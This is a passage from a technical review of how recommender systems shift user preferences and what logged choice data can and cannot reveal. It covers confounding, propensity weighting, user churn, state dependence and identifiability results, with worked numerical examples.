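With real users, a company would have to calculate these measures from the learned model. It would probably also train its recommender on simulated users, since testing an unsafe policy on real ones would be risky. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared the scores calculated from the learned model with the true scores, both for the long-horizon recommenders above and for new ones they trained on the learned model.

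| Long-horizon recommender | Current preferences: true / estimated | Random baseline: true / estimated | Sum: true / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 7.49 / 5.58 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained on learned model | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on true users | 5.28 / 5.42 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Penalized, trained on learned model | 5.48 / 5.78 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

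The learned model ranks both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding whether to use the penalty. Carroll and colleagues emphasize that it ranks the policies correctly, but it reverses the order of the two penalized recommenders, which have similar scores.

The estimates of the scores themselves are much less reliable. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the learned model, the estimated sum is 7.17, more than double the true value of 3.36. The estimate of engagement by current preferences is nearly perfect, at 6.49 compared with 6.40. Most of the error comes from the random baseline, which the model estimates at 1.48 when the true value is −1.83. This implies that users would have liked these items had they used the random recommender, when they would have disliked them. The model also gets the sign wrong for the other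 unpenalized recommender.

These errors make harmful policies look safer than they are. The true gap between the penalized and unpenalized recommenders trained on the learned model is 12.16 points, but the estimated gap is 7.98. A company that used the model to choose between the two would still choose correctly, but if it further investigated only policies with a negative score on the random baseline, it would wrongly clear both unpenalized recommenders.

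Estimating the random-baseline score requires the counterfactual part of the method, which was already the weaker part. But that part worked well for the penalized recommenders, so its weakness can't be the whole explanation. The unpenalized recommenders probably also produced user histories that were rare in the training data, because a policy that picks slates at random seldom pushes someone in the same direction for ten steps in a row. If so, the model is least accurate for strongly manipulative policies, which are the most important to detect.

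### Later versions and real users

An extended abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), contains an earlier version of the method. It also estimates shifts and penalizes unwanted ones, but it defines a "safe policy" rather than the safe shifts used in the 2022 paper.

No test of the method on real users appears to have been published. The publication list on Carroll's website doesn't include one, and the 2024 paper leaves work with real human data to the future. Such a test would face a problem that Curmei and colleagues point out. Platforms often infer what their items are like from the same users' ratings, so changing preferences could bias those estimates. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment because they knew where every item was on the circle.

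Related studies that do use real data address different questions. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) learns representations of users that change over time and tests them on datasets including one about books. The representations track changes in the categories of items people interact with, but the study mainly concerns shifts with outside causes and doesn't estimate how much the recommender contributed. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) starts a simulation from real film ratings, then applies an assumed rule for how preferences change. It leaves open what to do when users' preferences must be learned from data. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) examines whether modern recommenders get more clicks because they understand users better or because they exploit users' limited rationality.

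Carroll and colleagues suggest that, since nobody can observe real preferences, we should trust a model more if it predicts real behaviour well. This is a reasonable check on forecasts, but their own results show that a model can estimate engagement under the current policy almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the baseline. A stricter test would randomly assign some new users to the baseline recommender and compare their choices with the model's counterfactual predictions for similar users. This would still test only the model's predictions of choices, not the preferences behind them.

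## Why can logs from a recommender give the wrong answer?

Carroll and colleagues trained their network on random slates, but a working recommender uses people's past clicks to decide what to show them, which limits what they can click on next. The company then retrains the recommender on the new clicks, and the cycle repeats. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two people who like drama films, one of whom also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the system starts by recommending dramas to both, they rate the films highly, so it recommends more dramas. It never collects their ratings of horror or science fiction, so the two people appear in the logs to have the same taste.

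*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) calls this problem algorithmic confounding. It arises when someone models users' behaviour without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it. The user's preferences are the confounder, because they affect both what she clicks on now and, through her earlier clicks, what the system recommends.

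These logs pose four problems for studying preference change: the system targets particular people, users select what to watch, the slate limits their choices, and some users leave.

### Targeting by the system

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, and seeing videos about topic A doesn't change any user's preferences. Over a month, 500 users drift towards A by 0.3 for unrelated reasons, and the other 500 don't change. The recommender detects early signs of the drift, such as searches, so it shows A to each drifting user with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.2.

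| Users | Saw A? | Number | Rise in u | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Yes | 400 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Not drifting | Yes | 100 | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| Drifting | No | 100 | 0.3 | 5 | 500 |
| Not drifting | No | 400 | 0 | 1.25 | 500 |

The 500 users who saw A rose by 0.24 on average, because 400 of them were drifting anyway. The 500 who didn't see A rose by only 0.06. The videos therefore appear to have an effect of 0.18 when they have none, even if a researcher measures everyone's preferences perfectly.

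Inverse-propensity weighting can remove the false effect. It compares users who saw A with users who didn't, weighting each user by one divided by her probability of being in the group she was in. After weighting, half of each group is drifting, so both groups rise by 0.15 on average and the estimated effect is zero.

But suppose the recommender relied on searches that the log doesn't include. The researcher then can't tell which users were drifting. She knows only that half of the users saw A, so she assigns everyone a propensity of 0.5 and a weight of 2, which leaves the false effect at 0.18. If the log contains a partial record of the signal, such as a marker that flags 80% of the drifting users and 20% of the others, adjusting for it reduces the false effect only to 0.13.

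The researcher could avoid this problem if the platform had saved the probabilities. She could then weight by 0.8 and 0.2 without knowing what those numbers were based on. Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms at least log information about the recommender in use along with users' behaviour. Saved probabilities won't help if the recommender always shows its top-ranked item, because they are then all 0 or 1 and there is no overlap.

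Weighting is also unreliable when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the recommender showed A to drifting users with probability 0.99 and to the others with probability 0.01, only about five of the others would see it, and each would count as 100 people. One unusual person among those five could change the result. The problem gets worse over many steps because the weights multiply.

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, therefore group records with similar estimated propensities instead of weighting each record individually. Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within groups, as the false effect of 0.18 does when one looks at drifting users separately. They found the paradox in standard tests of recommenders, where a very small minority of heavily promoted items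 could change which system appeared best. They checked their method against two datasets in which users had responded to random items. Compared with standard testing, the method improved agreement with the random-item rankings of recommenders by 14% on one dataset and 40% on the other. The study is good evidence that the method helps to choose between recommenders, but it didn't test whether the method can detect preference change.

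### Self-selection by users

Random recommendations don't solve the problem if the researcher compares people by what they watched. Suppose the platform now offers A to a random half of its users. Drifting users watch it 80% of the time when it is offered, and the others 20% of the time. The people who watched A rise by 0.24 on average and everyone else rises by 0.12, although A still has no effect. If the researcher compares everyone who was offered A with everyone who wasn't, she correctly estimates an effect of zero, because chance determined who got the offer.

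Heavy use of a platform can also distort comparisons. *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses logs to estimate how recommending one item changes the probability that a user likes another. The researchers observed that people who have received a particular recommendation have often received many others too, and tend to like a smaller share of what they see. Simply comparing them with people who didn't receive it could therefore make a harmless recommendation seem to put people off other items.

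Their method divides the logs into short periods and, within each period, matches each user who received the recommendation with a similar user who didn't. They report that this removed the confounding from time and user features in two real datasets. However, the method assumes that there are no other confounders, so an event that the user features don't reflect, such as getting a puppy, could still bias its estimates. It also treats any positive feedback, such as a click, as evidence of liking.

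### Choices limited to the slate

If a user at u = 0 has a slate with five equally good videos on each topic, she picks A half the time. If the recommender switches to eight videos about A and two about B, she picks A 80% of the time, although her preferences haven't changed. An analyst who saw only her clicks and assumed both topics were equally available would estimate that she had moved to u = 1.39.

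A choice model that includes the slate can correct for this if the log records everything she saw and in what order. Order matters because people click more on items near the top. Chaney and colleagues approximate this in their simulations by giving the second item 57% of the weight of the first, and the tenth item 16%. But if the slate contains only videos about A, her choice can't be used to estimate how much she likes B.

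This limits what one can conclude from a recent analysis of social media records. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million engagement events from Meta to build a test for personalized AI assistants. It also examines how 1,554 sustained interests changed over time, classifying 77% as "reinforced", 13% as diminishing, 8% as emerging and 1% as short bursts. It presents these patterns as preference evolution.

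"Reinforced" here means that a user repeatedly engaged with the same category of content. This could happen because her interest was strong or because the recommender kept showing her that category. The records include posts that users skipped (about 64% of events), so they contain some evidence about exposure. But they don't include the probability that the recommender would show each post, only its hashtags, the time, the user ID and the type of response. The researchers also discarded candidate preferences that lacked repeated support, which may have increased the share of reinforced ones.

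The users in these records are also artificial, which makes it hard to study individuals. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten real people with similar interests and samples from the pool to create each user. A user who seems to lose interest in running and take up pottery might therefore be a mixture of a runner and a potter. The data also cover only 30 days. The test can still be useful for its main purpose, which is to check whether an assistant can keep up with a changing record. But the 77% figure doesn't measure how often people's preferences strengthen, or how much the recommender contributed.

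### Users who leave

The average preference on a platform can change because different people are using it. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. It classified listeners as niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with less popular music, and as popular-heavy if at least 70% were with popular music. It counted listeners as having left if they went 30 days in a row without an interaction. Close to half of the niche-heavy listeners left, compared with about a quarter of the popular-heavy ones.

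Suppose a service starts with two groups of 500 listeners. Popular music makes up 80% of what one group plays and 20% of what the other plays, so the average is 50%. If a quarter of the first group and half of the second leave, the average among those who remain is 56%. Someone comparing the two averages might conclude that the service had pushed people towards popular music, even though no listener's taste had changed.

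Shashidhar and colleagues explain the departures with a model in which everyone's preferences are fixed but people visit more often after good recommendations and less often after bad ones. The recommender learns mostly from the larger group, so it serves the smaller group less well. Members of the smaller group then visit less, which leaves the recommender with even less data about them. They prove that if the larger group's share of users is above a threshold, the smaller group can disappear. In one simulation, both groups visited more often at first, but then the smaller group began to leave, so a short log would have been misleadingly reassuring.

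The logs show that niche listeners left more often, but not that anyone's preferences stayed fixed, which is an assumption of the model. The researchers fitted the model to the platform's data and used it to simulate what listeners would do, and it predicted that niche listeners would leave. They regard this as concrete evidence for their explanation, but the simulated listeners followed the model's rules. A real listener might leave because the recommendations had changed her taste or because she had found a cheaper service.

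Following the same people over time prevents changes in membership from affecting the average, but the researcher can follow only those who stay. If the system puts some users off topic A and they quit because of it, the average change among the remaining users will be more favourable to A than the average change among all the original users.

### What happens when the loop repeats

These problems can build up as a company keeps retraining its recommender. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed preferences under several types of recommender. In one version, they trained each recommender once. In another, they retrained it at every step on all the data so far. They paired each user with the user whom the system considered most similar, and measured the overlap in what the two had consumed:

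overlap = items both users consumed / items either user consumed

For example, if two people have each watched ten films, with five in common, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%. Chaney and colleagues compared the overlap with what it would be under an ideal recommender that knew what every user would enjoy. Some overlap is desirable, since similar people should often watch similar things.

After a single round of training, users' behaviour became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment tended to be those whose behaviour had become most similar to their neighbours'.

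An analyst who treated behaviour as a direct measure of preference would conclude that these users' preferences had converged, even though the researchers had programmed them to stay fixed. The simulation therefore shows that behaviour can converge without preferences converging. It doesn't show which explanation is correct on any real platform, where both could apply.

Popularity may also depend heavily on chance. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2021) simulated 4,000 users with fixed preferences choosing among 200 items. When the system always recommended the item it predicted each user was most likely to choose, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. A platform's log records only one run, so a topic's popularity in the log may be a poor measure of how many people would have preferred it. Recommending random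 items some of the time made the simulated system more stable and more accurate. In a real system, it would also create some of the overlap that weighting needs.

### Separating preferences from recommendations

Some researchers have tried to remove the recommender's influence from data that platforms have already collected. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start from a table of users' ratings and treat it as a sum:

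observed ratings = true ratings + ratings due to recommendations

They acknowledge that separating the two is impossible without strong assumptions, since any rating could belong to either part. Their method makes five:

- The recommender predicts ratings from similarities between items, and some of its predictions become observed ratings when users follow and agree with them.
- An average probability can stand in for the unknown list of recommendations that users accepted.
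- Recommendations barely change a user's average rating or the overall size of an item's ratings.
- The influence of repeated rounds of recommendation shrinks at a steady rate, set by a single number α.
- The feedback is weak enough that its total effect stays finite.

The method then breaks the ratings into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like horror films. Each pattern has a strength, and under the five assumptions

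observed strength = true strength / (1 − α × true strength²)

With α = 1, a true strength of 0.5 becomes 0.67 and a true strength of 0.8 becomes 2.22, so feedback exaggerates strong patterns much more than weak ones. The method reverses the exaggeration by solving the equation for the true strength.

The method's answer depends on α, which the researcher has to choose. In this example, the stronger observed pattern is 3.3 times as strong as the weaker one. The true ratio works out to 1.6 if α is 1, and about 1.8 if α is 0.5. The "true" ratings also reflect advertising and friends, not only a person's own taste. Because the method uses a single snapshot, it can't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

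Sinha and colleagues also developed a score for how much feedback has affected a dataset. Two datasets from MusicLab, an online music experiment, provide a check on the score because one involved stronger social influence than the other. That one scored 0.15, and the other scored 0.11. Three MovieLens datasets scored between 0.28 and 0.38, the highest of the twelve datasets tested. Sadhukhan and colleagues used MovieLens ratings to estimate how past choices affect later ones, but MovieLens recommends films to its users, so a person who had rated many comedies might have later rated more of them partly because the site suggested them.

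Krauth and colleagues instead use what the platform knows about its own recommender. They want to estimate

P(rating | do(recommendation))

which is the probability of a rating if someone set the recommendation directly, rather than letting it depend on the user's past. They argue that past ratings affect new recommendations only through the system's predictions of what users like. Adjusting for those predictions should therefore break the loop. Their algorithm does this by changing how much each record counts in training, using the probability that the system would recommend each item given the history so far.

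The algorithm can work even when a platform never recommends the same item to a user twice, a rule that violates the overlap condition for standard weighting. In simulations, it improved predictions more than earlier corrections did. But a real platform might choose recommendations using information from outside the rating system, such as a user's location, and the adjustment could then miss a common cause. More importantly, the method assumes that each user's true preferences stay the same, so it can help a company learn from biased data what users like, but it doesn't estimate whether the recommendations changed those preferences.

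Natural experiments can also separate the recommender's effect from users' existing interests. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied nine months of browsing by 2.1 million Amazon users. They looked for products whose direct visits jumped suddenly while direct visits to the products recommended beside them did not. During such a jump, more people see the recommendation, but there is no sign that more people were already looking for the recommended product. A rise in clicks on that product can therefore be attributed to the recommendation.

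Suppose a hat's web page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on a recommendation for gloves. A celebrity then wears the hat on television, and 1,000 extra visitors produce 30 extra clicks on the gloves. The recommendation therefore seems to cause about three clicks per 100 visits, or three of the 12 clicks on a normal day. The other nine people would probably have found the gloves anyway, perhaps by searching.

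Across more than 4,000 products with such jumps, Sharma and colleagues estimated that at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without the recommendations. Counting every click as caused by the recommender would therefore overstate its effect by at least a factor of four. They caution that the estimate may not apply to other products or websites. People who visit during a sudden jump may also respond differently from regular shoppers. The estimate covers only visits to product pages, so it doesn't show whether recommendations changed what people wanted. Someone who clicks on gloves because Amazon recommended them may have wanted gloves all along.

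## Can a changing preference be recovered from choices alone?

Suppose a platform offers a user the same two topics every week, without targeting her, and keeps a perfect record of her choices for as long as a researcher likes. She never leaves the platform. Even then, the researcher might not be able to tell how her preferences changed, because different histories of preference can produce the same choices. Economists and statisticians have proved several results about what can be inferred from such records, all of which rely on assumptions about how people choose or change.

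### Stronger preferences or more consistent choices?

In the logit model, choices identify only the product βu, so a change in a user's behaviour may come from her preference, u, or her consistency, β. Suppose she picks A 60% of the time in spring and 75% in autumn. If β = 1 throughout, u rose from 0.405 to 1.099, so she likes A more than she did. But if u stayed at 0.405 and β rose from 1 to 2.71, her tastes stayed the same and she acted on them more reliably, perhaps because she was less tired or had learned her way around the site. Both explanations give the same probability to every possible sequence of choices, so observing more choices can't show which is right.

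Checking a choice model's predictions, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, can't distinguish the two explanations either, because both predict the user's choices equally well and differ only in whether her preferences changed.

Some conclusions don't require knowing β. If someone goes from picking A 40% of the time to picking it 60% of the time, she must have switched from preferring B to preferring A, because a positive β can exaggerate or blur a preference but can't reverse it. If β is unknown but constant, a rise from 60% to 75% means u grew by a factor of 2.71. Choices are more ambiguous when people plan ahead, since someone may pick A today as a means to something she wants later.

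### Lasting differences or real change?

When many people are each observed only briefly, lasting differences between them can look like state dependence, as they could in the film ratings. Suppose half of a platform's users choose A with probability 0.9 every time, and the other half choose it with probability 0.1. Users who have just chosen A will choose it again 82% of the time, even though nobody's preferences change.

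Suppose another platform's users are all alike, and each repeats her previous choice with probability 0.82 because that choice has affected what she wants. Each pair of consecutive choices is equally common on the two platforms, but sequences of three are not. The table shows the sequences that begin with A; those that begin with B mirror them.

| Three choices in a row | Lasting types | State dependence |
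|---|---|---|
| AAA | 36.5% | 33.6% |
| AAB | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| ABA | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| ABB | 4.5% | 7.4% |

With lasting types, AAB and ABA are equally common because each person's choices are equally likely to occur in any order. With state dependence, ABA is rarer because it requires two switches. A researcher who finds that order matters can therefore reject the idea that fixed differences explain everything. Detecting an effect of order may take a lot of data. If the two types chose A with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the share of AAA would differ from the share under matching state dependence by only about 0.1 percentage points.

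But order can matter even when choices have no effect on people. Suppose users on a third platform always pick the topic they currently prefer, and their preferences flip on their own with probability 0.18 each week. Their choices will produce exactly the percentages in the state-dependence column, and the match holds for sequences of any length. So even unlimited data of this kind can't show whether choosing A made people like it or they would have come to like it anyway.

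Real populations may also combine lasting types with state dependence. Three choices between two topics have eight possible sequences, whose probabilities must add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. A model with three types of user has eleven unknowns, because each type has its own probability of starting with A, of choosing A after A and of choosing A after B, and two more numbers are needed for the types' shares of the population. Three choices per user can't determine them all.

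The economist James Heckman's research on employment around 1980 brought prominence to the distinction between state dependence and heterogeneity (lasting differences between people). People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work later. Unemployment may have caused this, for example by eroding their skills, or they may already have differed from other workers in ways the data don't record. Heckman called the pattern "spurious" state dependence if it comes only from such differences.

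Grocery shopping raises the same question, because shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that this inertia remained after they allowed flexibly for lasting differences in taste. They also concluded that it didn't come from temporary shifts in taste that carry over from one purchase to the next, which would resemble the preferences that flip on their own. Price changes make it possible to test such explanations. If a shopper tries a brand because of a discount and keeps buying it at the normal price, her earlier tastes are a less likely explanation, unless the shop timed the discount to match a rise in demand.

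A past purchase could affect the next one because it changes the shopper's preferences (loyalty), because it saves the effort of searching, or because it teaches the shopper about the product's quality, which changes beliefs rather than preferences. Dubé and colleagues found that their data fitted loyalty but not search or learning. The study is good evidence that people's choices can change what they want, but supermarkets don't rearrange their shelves for each shopper, so the result doesn't show how well the same test would work on a personalized feed.

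The size of the effect is less certain. Michael Keane found in 1997 that estimates of state dependence shrink as models of heterogeneity improve, though not to zero. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, examine another source of error. Records usually begin after people have been shopping for years, so the first purchase in the data partly reflects earlier ones that the researcher can't see. Handling this incorrectly can bias the estimate of state dependence by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Simonov and colleagues estimate the missing starting points along with the rest of the model, which requires assuming that prices and choices have settled into a stable pattern. They consider this plausible for established grocery products, but it would be much less plausible for someone who joined a video platform last month.

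### Recovering hidden types and states

When lasting types are the right explanation, three choices can reveal a surprising amount. Suppose a researcher knows that there are two types with fixed probabilities of choosing A, but doesn't know the probabilities or how common each type is. Let S be the sum of the two probabilities and Q their product. Then

P(AA) = S × P(A) − Q

P(AAA) = S × P(AA) − Q × P(A)

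On the platform with lasting types, P(A) = 0.5, P(AA) = 0.41 and P(AAA) = 0.365. Solving the equations gives S = 1 and Q = 0.09, and the only two numbers with that sum and product are 0.9 and 0.1. The average of 0.5 then implies that each type makes up half the users.

On the platform with state dependence, where all users are alike, the same calculation wrongly implies that 61% of them choose A with probability 0.82 and the rest never choose it. The researcher could notice the mistake in this case, because those two types would produce the sequence ABA 7.4% of the time, but it actually occurs 1.6% of the time.

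*Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) contains a more general theorem about models in which each person belongs to a hidden group and the researcher observes three things about her. The data determine the size of each group and how its members behave, though the numbering of the groups is arbitrary. The result can fail for unusual parameter values, such as when two groups behave identically. It also requires at least two of the three observations to have at least as many possible values as there are groups. A model with two groups and three choices between A and B meets this requirement, even if each group's probabilities vary from week to week.

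The theorem assumes that the three observations are independent within each group. If the groups are lasting types, this means that a person's earlier choices don't affect her later ones, which rules out state dependence.

The theorem still applies when the hidden group is what someone wants this week instead of a permanent type, as in a hidden Markov model. Given this week's state, the choices made last week, this week and next week are independent of each other, so three consecutive choices are enough for a model with two states. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) applies this approach to hidden Markov models in general. For models with more states, it treats several past choices as one observation and several future choices as another. With this grouping, seven consecutive choices between two topics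 are enough for four states.

These results require that each state has its own fixed choice probabilities and that the current state carries some information about the next one. The researcher also has to know how many states there are. Ordinary hidden Markov models also assume that the transition probabilities don't depend on what the person saw or picked, so they describe preferences that change on their own. The method recovers the probability that someone in a given state chooses A, not u itself. If a user moves to a new state and her probability of choosing A rises from 60% to 75%, the researcher can't tell whether the user's preference or her consistency changed.

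In *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, Hu and Shum (2008) allow the hidden state to depend on what the researcher observed in the previous period. In one example, a shopper picks a brand, sees a number of advertisements and has hidden beliefs about each brand. This closely resembles someone using a recommender, with slates in place of advertisements and preferences in place of beliefs. Hu and Shum prove that five consecutive periods of data determine how the observed and hidden variables change together, or four if the rules of change stay the same over time.

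Their proof also requires strong assumptions. The next period can depend only on the current one, and last period's hidden state can't directly affect what the researcher observes now. Different hidden states must produce distinguishable data, so a weekly record of whether someone chose A or B is too coarse to distinguish ten levels of preference. The researcher also has to choose a scale for the hidden state, because the data don't provide one. If the recommender responds to searches that the log omits, and those searches also predict what users will want, the model may be wrong however many periods of data the researcher has.

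### Identification results for recommenders

Dean and Morgenstern ask when a system can recover a person's initial preferences from ratings if every recommendation changes their preferences through biased assimilation. Each rating equals the person's current liking for an item.

Suppose a user has initial preferences of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.48 for three features, and the system shows her three items one at a time, each with a different one of these features. With η = 0.5, which controls how far each item moves her preferences, her ratings will be 0.60, 0.53 and 0.34. The second and third ratings are lower than her initial preferences because the earlier items have shifted her preferences towards their own features. A researcher who assumed that her tastes were fixed would treat the ratings as her initial preferences, but one who knew the rule by which her preferences change could undo the changes.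 Given the first rating, for example, the rule implies that the researcher should multiply the second by 1.20, which gives the original 0.64. If the researcher wrongly believed that η was 0.2, the estimate would be 0.57.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that such a reconstruction is possible if the items cover every dimension of preference. Otherwise, some differences between users may never affect their ratings. For example, if the system only shows the first item, all users who start with a liking of 0.60 for it will always give the same ratings as each other, whatever they think of the other two features.

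The guarantee is local, so the ratings can be used to distinguish the true initial preferences from similar ones but not necessarily from very different ones. It also requires exact ratings, known item features and a known rule of change. Dean and Morgenstern leave noisy ratings to future work. Ratings on a known scale avoid the βu problem, so the result doesn't carry over directly to clicks.

In *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) model a user's hidden preferences as depending on her previous preferences and on the behaviour of other people in her social network, without assuming a particular rule of change. They prove that a model that has learned the process generating the data can recover each component of her preferences "up to an invertible transformation". If the true value is u, the recovered value might be u³ or −u, but different true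 values always give different recovered values.

Recovering preference states up to an invertible transformation is enough to show whether a preference changed, but not by how much. If u rises from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2, the two shifts are equal, but a method that returns u³ would give shifts of 1 and 7. The transformation can also reverse a comparison between recommenders. Suppose one system leaves every user at u = 1, and another leaves half of them at 0 and half at 1.8. The average is higher under the first system (1 compared with 0.9), but after cubing it is higher under the second (2.92 compared with 1). For the same reason, the recovered states may not determine whether the average induced shift is positive or negative.

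The theorem relies on social networks that vary a great deal. Recovering a preference with n components requires at least 2n + 1 network conditions with sufficiently distinct effects, so ten components would require 21. The components must also change independently of one another, given the user's previous state and social network. Li and colleagues tested their recommender in simulations built from three datasets and measured the accuracy and variety of its recommendations. Those measures don't show whether the recommender recovered users' true preferences.

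Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, prove that stable preferences cannot always be separated from those that vary with circumstances. Suppose a model describes a diner using two numbers, a stable taste of 1 and a changeable taste that is 0 on weekdays and 1 at weekends. A second model replaces the stable number with the sum of the two, then subtracts the changeable one before predicting what she will order. Both models make identical predictions, but the second model's supposedly stable number rises from 1 to 2 every weekend. Wang and colleagues call this ambiguity "preference entanglement" and show that a larger sample does not remove it.

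Wang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by restricting the model. The hidden circumstances must follow a specified type of probability distribution that depends on known facts about the user, and their effect on preferences must follow a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the same facts. Those facts must vary enough, and the chosen distribution and polynomial must be correct. The records of what people picked must also determine the underlying scores that the model gives to items, which they acknowledge is a stronger requirement than being able to fit the records. Even when these conditions hold, they recover the changeable preferences only up to invertible transformations and the order of the components.

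Their method ranked first on all twelve measures of recommendation quality under changed conditions, beating the best alternative by up to 25.6%. The restrictions therefore seem useful for prediction. But models that mix stable and changeable preferences can predict equally well, so the rankings don't prove that this method separated the two correctly. The paper also assumes that the rules connecting circumstances to preferences stay the same, and it doesn't model change caused by the recommender. Its negative result is still a reason to be cautious about interpreting part of a neural network's hidden state as a person's lasting taste.

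### What can resolve the ambiguity

The simplest solution to the βu problem is to assume that the choice model stays fixed. If β = 1 throughout, every change in the log-odds of choosing A is a change in preference. This is a strong assumption for someone who is still learning to use a platform, or who is tired on some days and alert on others.

A platform could partly test whether a user's tastes or her consistency changed by using standard menus, which offer her the same pairs of items every few months, so that differences in the slate don't explain changes in her choices. Suppose she originally picked A over B and C over D 60% of the time each. If her consistency, β, rises from 1 to 2.71 and her tastes stay the same, both rates will rise to 75%. If only the rate for A rises, a general increase in consistency can't explain the change. If both rise, she may have become more consistent or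 developed stronger tastes in both cases.

Attaching a cost to A can separate these possibilities. If she has to wait a few seconds to watch A, and c is how much she dislikes the wait, measured in the same units as u, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u − c)))

She picks A half the time when c = u, regardless of β. If she has only become more consistent, she will still be indifferent at c = 0.405, but if she likes A more, she will be indifferent at c = 1.099. The test works only if her dislike of waiting stays the same. The menus could also influence her, as the items did in Dean and Morgenstern's model, so a platform might want to use them rarely.

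Randomized exposure addresses the other ambiguity. Suppose each of the three platforms gives a random half of its users only A one week and the other half only B, then lets everyone choose freely the next week. Both groups pick A 50% of the time on the platform with lasting types and on the one where preferences flip on their own. On the platform with state dependence, 82% of the users who got A pick A the next week, compared with 18% of those who got B. The experiment can therefore distinguish explanations that passive data can't, however much is collected, provided that an assigned item affects people in the same way as one they choose. *Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch* instead tests for state dependence using cases where people consume something other than what they chose, as when a car-hire customer receives a free upgrade. But random assignment doesn't solve the βu problem,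 because exposure to A might make people more consistent without making them like it more.

Measurements from outside the platform can help with both problems. For example, a survey answer may reflect what someone wants without depending on how consistently she clicks. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) gives conditions for recovering a hidden process that several observers watch at once. The theorem about hidden groups also applies to three measurements from the same week, such as a click, a survey answer and a purchase elsewhere. If the measurements are independent given what people currently want, they can determine the share of users in each of two preference states that week, without assuming anything about how preferences change from week to week. But if a bad mood affects all three measurements, the groups the method finds may differ in mood rather than preference.

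## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover when a person's goals change?

People sometimes choose things they don't enjoy because of what comes later. For example, a user might spend her evening on an Italian lesson instead of a comedy because she wants to speak better Italian the next day. If we fit a logit model that leaves out future benefits, we would mistake this for a liking for lessons. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from her behaviour, taking into account that she may plan ahead. These methods start with a policy and look for the reward function behind it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

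Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward function never changes. Some newer ones let it change, so they could in principle detect when a person's goals changed. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and letting the reward function change adds many more possible explanations.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study an entropy-regularized planner, someone who maximizes her total reward plus a bonus for varying her choices. The size of the bonus depends on λ, and γ is the weight she gives to the next step relative to the present one. She follows a logit rule, but scores each option by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. They assume that the researcher knows λ, so the βu ambiguity doesn't arise. They also assume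 that the researcher knows γ, how each action affects the next state, and the exact probability π(a|s) that the planner takes action a in state s.

Even this isn't enough to determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s_next)]

leads to the same behaviour, where E stands for the expected value. The function v is the total future value of being in each state, which the researcher can't observe. If there are n states and k actions, the reward function has nk unknown numbers, but the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1), so n of them remain free.

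Suppose the user chooses between a lesson and a comedy every evening. Her state is whether she practised the evening before, and she picks the lesson 73% of the time in either state. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, at least two explanations fit her choices.

| Explanation | Enjoyment of the lesson minus the comedy | Benefit of having practised the evening before | Chance of picking the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
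| She enjoys lessons | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| She wants to speak Italian | −0.8 | 2 | 73% |

If she enjoys lessons, v in the formula is 0 whether or not she has practised. If she wants to speak Italian, v is 2 when she has practised and 0 when she hasn't. That benefit of 2 comes tomorrow and is worth 1.8 to her tonight. She loses 0.8 by missing the comedy, so the lesson is better by 1.

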